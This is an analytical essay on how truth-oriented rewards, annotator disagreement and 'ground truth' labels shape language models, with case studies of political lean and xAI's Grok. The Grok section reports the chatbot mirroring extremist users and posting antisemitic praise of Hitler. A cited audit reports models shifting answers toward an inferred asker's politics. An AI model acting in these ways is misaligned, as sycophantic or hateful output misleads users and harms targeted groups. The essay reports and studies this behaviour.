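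No event next year will settle the age of the Earth. The developer could ask the model to predict what age a laboratory will report for a new rock sample from Greenland, but a young-Earth believer can predict this correctly too. She expects the laboratory to report billions of years because she thinks its method is broken. The reward would teach the model to predict the ages geologists report without showing whether those ages are right.

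A better question would be whether two dating methods that rely on different elements will agree. An annotator who thinks the methods are unreliable should expect them to disagree. If she instead thinks all radioactive decay was once faster by the same factor, she will also expect agreement, and the developer will need another question.

### Feedback from other models

Developers increasingly have a language model judge answers in place of people. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and gives a score, which serves as the reward. This costs little and can cover any subject, but only what the judge has learned ties its scores to the truth.

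Chen, Asai and colleagues tried using a model to judge the overall quality of answers from 0 to 10. Training Qwen3-8B on these ratings increased the share of false claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting an answer's factual error raised the rating by only 0.1. This is evidence against using a general judge of quality as a fact-checker, but not against using models to check facts. Their successful reward also depended on a model's verdict, but that model was given web pages and told to look for contradictions.

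Turtel and colleagues warn that a judge that only reconsiders the information the trained model already had can pass on its own biases. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) raises the related concern that a judge and the model it evaluates may fail in the same ways.

The feedback becomes circular when the model judges itself. Tian and colleagues tested a version of their method without Wikipedia. It turned each claim into a question, asked a model that question 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of the most common answer. Only the Wikipedia version produced both more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones, though the version without it came close.

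Suppose the developer uses the model trained on the panel's labels to score claims, and it answers "6,000 years" 18 times out of 20. The score Tian and colleagues describe depends on how consistently the model answers the question, not on whether the claim matches the model's usual answer. "The Earth is 6,000 years old" and "the Earth is 4.5 billion years old" would therefore both score 0.9. Training on these scores would push the model towards subjects on which its answers are consistent, whether or not those answers are true. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about methods for detecting hallucinations, finding that they "detect consistency, not correctness".

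*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a partly circular method, in which the reward depends on what the original model already knew, after a verification step. Training therefore needs no web searches. A model could learn from this reward to state its knowledge more faithfully, but it couldn't learn that its knowledge was wrong unless the verification had caught the error.

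Whether a judge can correct the panel depends on how the judge was trained. If the developer trains one on the panel's labels, it will repeat the panel's verdicts with fewer careless mistakes. A judge from another company would probably give the correct age of the Earth because its pretraining data includes many geology texts. It would be less useful for facts that few people have written about and for misconceptions that are common in that data. Methods that search for labels consistent with one another depend on pretraining in the same way.

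### Making doubtful labels count for less

The developer may prefer to keep the panel's labels and correct for the annotators' ignorance. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how well an annotator's choices are likely to match what she would really prefer. In a setting where unreliable feedback was likely, the adjusted method produced preference models that valued factuality more than those produced by existing methods.

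A simple formula of this kind is

P(A chosen over B) = exp(c × r(A)) / (exp(c × r(A)) + exp(c × r(B))),

where c is the developer's estimate of how well the annotator can judge the comparison. At c = 1 this is the usual formula. At c = 0 the annotator's choice is a coin toss, and the label has no effect on the scores.

This works for an annotator who has never heard of radiometric dating and guesses, but it can backfire for one with a false belief. Suppose, as before, that 70% of annotators prefer the answer that gives the Earth's age as 6,000 years. With c = 1, the best-fitting scores put that answer ahead by 0.85. If the developer doubts the annotators and lowers c to 0.5, the lead doubles to about 1.7, because under the formula, a 70% majority among poor judges implies a larger difference in quality than the same majority among good ones. A low c does reduce these labels' influence on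 what the reward model learns from all comparisons together, such as a general preference for well-sourced answers. But the labels stop favouring the false date only when c reaches zero, and they favour the true one only when c is negative. To choose the right value, the developer must already know whether the annotators' choices about the Earth's age are uninformative or more often wrong than right.

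She might try to find the bad labels automatically. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare each text's label with the labels of the most similar texts. They use how often these labels agree to estimate how often annotators mislabel each category, then flag the labels that agree least with those of similar texts. On 11 datasets about harmful language, the method flagged an average of 6.16% of labels as errors, and more than 15% in the worst case, though people did not verify all the flagged labels.

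The method assumes that similar texts have the same true label and that, within a group of similar texts, the error rate doesn't depend on what a text says. The first assumption is doubtful for factual claims, since "the Earth is 6,000 years old" and "the Earth is 4.5 billion years old" are similar sentences with opposite true labels. Even if that assumption held, the method would fail on the panel. Suppose a randomly chosen annotator labels each of the 100 claims about the Earth's age, so about 30 labels are right. Most labels on similar claims would be wrong, so the method would treat most of the 30 correct labels as mistakes and replace them with false ones.

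### Scoring that rewards "I don't know"

A model that can't determine the truth can at least decline to answer, but most tests discourage this. They usually give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

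Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75 the loss is 3 points (the 2025 preprint gives it as 2, but this is a misprint). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore beats "I don't know" exactly when p is above t. At a threshold of 0.75, answering gains 0.2 points in expectation when the model is 80% sure and loses 0.2 when it is 70% sure.

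In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers tried this scoring on four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a precaution in which each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. On 4,326 factual questions, the precaution reduced wrong answers but also removed some correct ones, so it lowered ordinary accuracy. When the question stated the scoring rule, models with the precaution scored higher at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

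They proposed the rule for tests, but Chen, Asai and colleagues had already trained models with something close to an extreme version of it. Their reward for short answers is 1 for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold approaching 1. The reward alone never gives the model a reason to answer. It still answers because training also penalizes it for moving away from the original model. When that penalty was too weak, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers. When it was strong enough, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in a set about obscure facts, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

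All of this depends on the answer key. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a key may leave out a valid answer, in which case the model loses points for being right. An isolated gap does limited damage, but a key that contains a false belief penalises true answers on a whole subject. Suppose the developer uses the panel's majority verdicts as the key to the 1,000 claims, with a threshold of 0.75. Suppose also that those verdicts are right on all 900 ordinary claims and wrong on all 100 about the Earth's age. Three models would then score as follows.

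| Model | Score by the panel's key | Score by the true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the panel's answers | 1,000 | 600 |
| Says "I don't know" about the Earth's age | 900 | 900 |
| Gives the true answers | 600 | 1,000 |

Scored against the panel's key, the truthful model ranks last, below one that admits ignorance. The penalty for errors, which should discourage confident falsehoods, here penalizes confident true answers. A model trained on these scores would become well calibrated to the key, so the answers it gave with 95% confidence would match the key 95% of the time. A test based on the same key would not reveal the problem.

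The result changes if one randomly chosen annotator grades each answer, instead of the panel's majority. On the Earth's age, 30% of the panel dissents, so the false answer counts as right 70% of the time. That is below the threshold of 0.75, so the model does best by saying "I don't know". At a threshold of 0.5, it would give the false answer. Scoring against individual annotators can therefore turn a disputed falsehood into an abstention, but only if enough annotators dissent to keep the false answer's chance of being marked right below the threshold.

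### Which methods could correct the panel?

| Method | What determines the verdict | Likely effect on the Earth's-age claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | The texts the developer chooses | Corrects the panel if the texts follow geology |
| Calculation | Arithmetic and supplied measurements | Corrects it where reliable measurements exist |
| Forecast outcomes | Later events, as someone reports them | Corrects it only where the two views predict different events |
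| Another model's feedback | What that model learned | Corrects it if the judge learned geology from other sources |
| The model's own confidence | What the model has already learned | Leaves the panel's belief in place |
| Agreement among similar labels | The most common label | Removes labels that were correct |
| Adjusting for annotators' knowledge | The developer's estimate of what they know | Corrects it only if she knows where they are wrong |
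| Rewarding abstention | The answer key | Makes the model confident in the panel's answers if the panel wrote the key |

Reference texts look like the best choice here, because geologists have written a great deal about the Earth's age and the developer doesn't need to know in advance where the panel is wrong. She can check all 1,000 majority verdicts against the texts and will find that nearly every conflict concerns the same subject. That pattern lets her adjust for the annotators' knowledge by setting c to zero for every claim about the distant past, including those her texts don't cover. She can then have the model abstain on these claims unless a calculation or a judge with independent knowledge can settle them.

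Iterative label refinement would still rely on the panel to judge which answer is better, and a penalty for agreeing with mistaken users would still need somebody to identify the mistakes.

The order of training matters too. If the developer corrects the model with reference texts and then runs ordinary preference training with the same panel, the panel will again favour 6,000 years as the Earth's age. She would have to keep the reference check in the reward throughout, or not give the panel questions about the Earth's age.

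## Who decides which label is the true one?

When the developer corrects the panel with geology texts, she decides to trust geologists over her annotators. Few people would object to that choice on the Earth's age, but every set of labels depends on a similar decision, which developers often don't state. They call the labels they train and test against the "ground truth", which makes the labels sound discovered. People produce them in several steps, and each step can change which answer counts as correct.

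### How people make a ground truth

Before a label can be called true, somebody has to write guidelines that define it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of a player who tells another, "you are awful at this". The message may be toxic under the rules of an online game, but it isn't hate speech if the guidelines require an attack on a protected group. Two annotators following different guidelines can therefore give opposite labels and both be right.

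Developers increasingly give the guidelines to a language model instead of a person. In tests of nine models on five datasets, Casanova and colleagues found that the models often stuck to a concept they had already learned. When a model got an example wrong, an improved prompt corrected it only 34.8% of the time. When given a definition meant for a different task, the models changed their labels but remained just as confident.

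The developer then has to combine the labels. In 2020 a team from Google, Stanford and Amazon published GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that annotators had tagged with 28 categories of emotion. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski describes how five annotators tagged the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third admiration, a fourth gratitude, and the fifth approval and desire. The GoEmotions team kept any emotion that at least two people had chosen, so the published label is "approval", which three of the five hadn't picked.

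Kucharski compared individual annotators' labels with the published ones and found that they generally matched poorly. A language model trained on the published labels matched them better than 87% of the annotators did. The model had learned to predict the result of the team's rule, which doesn't mean that it understood emotions better than people. It did poorly on other collections of emotional text until researchers trained it further. A model trained on the young-Earth panel's majority verdicts could pass the same test and still be wrong about the Earth's age.

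Developers may also send disputed items to an expert, or remove annotators who disagree with the others too often. Removal can make a dataset look more reliable while discarding the more accurate annotators. On the young-Earth panel, a believer disagrees with the majority verdict on about 9% of the 1,000 claims, all through slips, while someone who accepts an old Earth disagrees on about 19%. If the developer removes everyone above 15%, only the believers remain, and agreement on the claims about the Earth's age rises from 58% to 100%.

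### Disagreement as error and as information

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation from seven conferences and objected to this whole approach. They argue that researchers treat annotators as "noisy sensors" and disagreement as an error to remove statistically, when it often carries information. For example, people are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and a majority vote discards what they noticed. In one study they cite, changing who sat on a simulated jury changed 14% of the verdicts on whether comments were toxic. Another study found that 42% of experiments dropped minority groups during data cleaning because the groups were small.

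Munir and colleagues describe workers who guess what the requester wants because they fear losing their pay. Labels from these workers may match neither the facts nor the workers' own opinions, and high agreement could just mean that everyone made the same guess. They recommend recording the spread of answers and the reasons for them, and letting people who know the context discuss difficult cases.

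Some questions have one correct answer whatever annotators think. Kucharski contrasts emotions with the weight of an ox, which visitors to a livestock show guessed by eye in a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds, and it would have weighed the same if their guesses had averaged 900 pounds instead of 1,197.

Munir and colleagues partly allow for this. They say that the correct label is a distribution of people's experiences, but they limit this claim to subjective matters such as safety, toxicity and identity. Elsewhere, they describe ground truth in general as something people manufacture. People do make labels, including the label on the ox, since somebody had to read the scales and write down a number. But that doesn't mean people decided how much the ox weighed.

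Whether to preserve disagreement depends on what causes it. If annotators divide over "Schools should spend more time on religion", they may agree on every relevant fact and still want different things, so a true-or-false label would be a mistake and a record of who holds which view would be more useful. If they divide over "Dinosaurs are extinct", some are counting birds as dinosaurs and others aren't, and the developer can end most of the dispute by rewriting the ambiguous claim. If they divide over "The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old", both sides understand the claim and one of them is wrong, so rewriting it won't help.

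Many claims mix facts with values. "Nuclear power is too dangerous" depends partly on how many people it kills, which is a factual matter, and partly on how much risk is acceptable. A developer can label only the factual part, but she has to decide which part that is. Sorting claims into facts and values settles much of the argument, whoever does it. A creationist might say that the age of the Earth is a matter of faith on which a model should stay neutral, and a campaigner might present a policy she favours as a finding of science.

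Political loyalty doesn't always distort factual labels. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) analyzed crowd workers' judgments of politicians' statements and found no evidence that workers rated statements as truer when the speaker belonged to their own side. The workers did overrate statements from the Australian Labor Party, possibly because they didn't know the party.

### Reward models trained for truth

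One might hope to keep politics out of a model by training it only on facts that nobody disputes. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tried something close to this and got a surprising result. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, starting from three sizes of Pythia, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used four datasets:

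- TruthfulQA, the collection of questions about popular misconceptions
- SciQ, a set of science questions
- FEVER, claims about people and things checked against Wikipedia
- 4,000 very obvious facts and falsehoods that language models had written

They then used each reward model to score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, both written by GPT-3.5 Turbo in a similar style. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left.

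Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. One was that the datasets contained political material, but they found it in only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. The other was that false statements and right-leaning ones shared similar wording. If both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing the word. To check this, they used a very simple model that learned only from short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on the 4,000 generated statements but showed no clear relation to the results on the other three datasets.

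A third explanation is that the facts favour the left. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, cites the experiment in support and suggests that a truthful model will accept the scientific consensus on climate and public health, which the left accepts more readily. The breakdown by topic doesn't fit this very well. The summed effects in Fulay and colleagues' regression for the truth-trained models put left-leaning statements ahead by about 0.23 on labour unions but only 0.07 on climate change. Yet whether unions deserve support is largely a question of values, and no scientific consensus settles it. Right-leaning statements were ahead by about 0.02 on healthcare and 0.15 on the death penalty.

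The lean could instead come from pretraining. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, estimated the political leaning of documents in several training collections. They classified 4.46% of sampled documents in The Pile, the training data for the Pythia models, as left-leaning and 1.75% as right-leaning. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training text correlated strongly with the models' positions (0.88), though this can't establish the cause.

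There is also evidence that a reward model keeps some of the values of the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma. The same developer had trained one of each on the same preferences. When these two scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

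So Fulay and colleagues' training may have exposed a lean that was already in Pythia, perhaps because the text it learned from associates a factual tone with left-leaning authors. That is a guess, and an older finding they cite, that pretrained models leaned further right than their fine-tuned versions, counts against it. Training the same reward models to prefer false statements would test it. If the lean reversed, the truth labels would be responsible for it, but if the models still leaned left, the labels would be very unlikely to be the cause.

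Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. Later studies have looked at what chatbots write, and they disagree about how to measure its political lean. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on three different tests, but that their answers moved to the right when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the lean in earlier studies may result from forcing a model to pick from a list of answers. Neither objection explains Fulay and colleagues' result, because their reward models scored statements without knowing who was asking and without choosing from a list. Training on undisputed facts can change how a model scores disputed values, so a developer should measure the effect instead of assuming it is zero.

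### Grok's instructions

In other cases, a developer sets the standard openly. Elon Musk's company xAI describes its chatbot Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". In May 2025 the company began publishing Grok's system prompts, the instructions that the model receives before a user's message. These show part of how xAI pursues that aim. TechYes, reposting a report by The Verge, quotes one in which xAI told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and did not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

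Earlier that year, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, users had found a rather different instruction in Grok 3's prompt, which was to avoid sources that named Musk or Donald Trump as major spreaders of misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said that an employee had added it without approval.

In early July, after Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", xAI changed the prompt again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that xAI now told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler.

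PolitiFact notes that the posts came after Grok was instructed to distrust the media, but xAI gave another explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that an update late on 7 July had mistakenly restored some old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it had traced the behaviour through experiments to three of these lines. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

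If xAI is right, much of the failure was a form of sycophancy, with Grok matching extremists who wrote to it. Outsiders couldn't easily check this. Willison found that the line about offending people was missing from the prompt history xAI had published.

The New York Times measured a slower change in Grok's politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute, under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

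When Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation", Musk complained. WUSF (2025) reports that he promised to fix this by the next morning, and that the answer became "low fertility rates", a concern of his. Grok could not have checked either answer as a fact. An instruction to seek the truth can't determine the answer to such a question, so in practice Musk's preference determined it.

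The answers that moved left suggest that the owner's control was also limited. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Instructions select among things the model has already learned, and they don't give it a new way to find out when a newspaper is wrong. Asking for objectivity may not help much. *PolBiX* (2025) tested six models as fact-checkers and found that a few tended towards political bias, which explicit requests for objectivity did not reduce.

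### A standard for government purchases

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. To meet the first, truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. To meet the second, ideological neutrality, it must not favour ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

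The truth-seeking principle is hard to fault as a description of what people want from a model, but it is difficult to apply when a factual claim has become partisan. Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a research funding proposal, objects that the order requires both truth and neutrality without specifying how to measure them or what to do when they conflict. It points out that being neutral about whether the Earth is flat would be inaccurate.

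In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to obtain items from vendors including an acceptable use policy, model documentation, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. This approach relies mainly on disclosure, which would have helped with Grok, and it avoids having officials draw up a list of true statements.

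But somebody still has to rule on the complaints. If a federal employee reports that a model gave the Earth's age as 4.5 billion years and calls this bias against his religion, the reference to scientific inquiry should protect the model. If the complaint is about a climate forecast, the outcome may depend more on who reviews it. A vendor that wants to keep its contract also has a reason to avoid any answer that attracts complaints, even if the answer is true. OpenAI had a similar problem when it gave weight to users' ratings of GPT-4o.

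### Whom should the labels follow?

These cases reflect three views about authority: defer to expert consensus, represent many viewpoints, or distrust the consensus and look elsewhere. Geology offers a fair test of all three, because geologists have been right about the Earth's age but were once wrong about something nearly as basic, whether continents move. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved. He pointed to matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic, but nobody knew of a force that could move a continent. In 1950 most geologists, particularly in the United States, still rejected the idea. By the end of the 1960s, after surveys of the sea floor, most accepted it.

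Hagendorff argues that honesty on scientific questions often means following the best available evidence or the consensus of experts, even if one political side objects. A model that gives fringe claims equal weight would look more neutral but would be less honest. Deferring to expert consensus gives the right label for the age of the Earth. But in 1950 it would have labelled "the continents have moved thousands of kilometres" false, and a model trained on that label would have been confidently wrong. Hagendorff also weakens his case by extending it from facts to values, because agreement among climate scientists isn't evidence about how to weigh fairness against loyalty.

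Representation would have done better in 1950, because a dataset that recorded the spread of opinion among geologists would have preserved Wegener's view as a minority position, and a model could have learned that the matter was open. For the Earth's age, the result depends on whose opinions the developer records, since almost no geologists support 6,000 years but 70% of the panel does. The policy therefore still requires choosing an authority, because somebody has to decide whose opinions to count.

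Rewarding balance between political sides has a similar limit. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a reward that is highest for answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference answer, with a check that the answer is still helpful. This is a sensible way to correct one-sided framing on contested topics. But for the Earth's age, the midpoint between the scientific and young-Earth answers would be about 2.25 billion years, which neither side believes.

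It can be reasonable to distrust a consensus, because experts can share a mistake, and those who depend on their colleagues' approval may be slow to point it out. A sceptic in 1950 would have been right to doubt that the continents were fixed. But doubt alone wouldn't have led her to Wegener's theory of continental drift, because other theories also rejected the consensus, including one in which the Earth had expanded. On the Earth's age, the same distrust leads to the believers' own position, that geologists are biased and their dates worthless.

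Suppose a developer labels 100 questions by following expert consensus, which is right on 95 of them. If she instead overrides it on 10 questions picked at random, she can expect to turn nine or ten correct labels into wrong ones and to correct at most one error. Overriding the experts improves her labels only if she can pick out questions on which they are wrong more than half the time and her own answer is right more often than theirs. To do that, she needs evidence about the particular question, which an instruction to be sceptical doesn't provide.

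A better guide is whether a profession's opinion would be different if the facts were different, which is Nozick's sensitivity condition applied to a group. Geologists changed their minds about the continents within about a decade of getting new measurements, while young-Earth belief has not changed despite a century of radiometric dating. This is a reason to prefer geologists even when they are wrong, because labels that follow their opinion will eventually be corrected.

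The developer in 1950 couldn't have known that Wegener would be proved right, but she could have seen that some geologists who knew the evidence well took his side. One was Arthur Holmes, who had done as much as anyone to establish that the Earth was billions of years old. Dissent of that kind would have justified the label "disputed", and no comparable dissent exists today among people who date rocks. She could also have stored the date and the reasons with each label. When the sea-floor surveys came in, she could then have found and changed the labels that rested on the objection that no force could move a continent.
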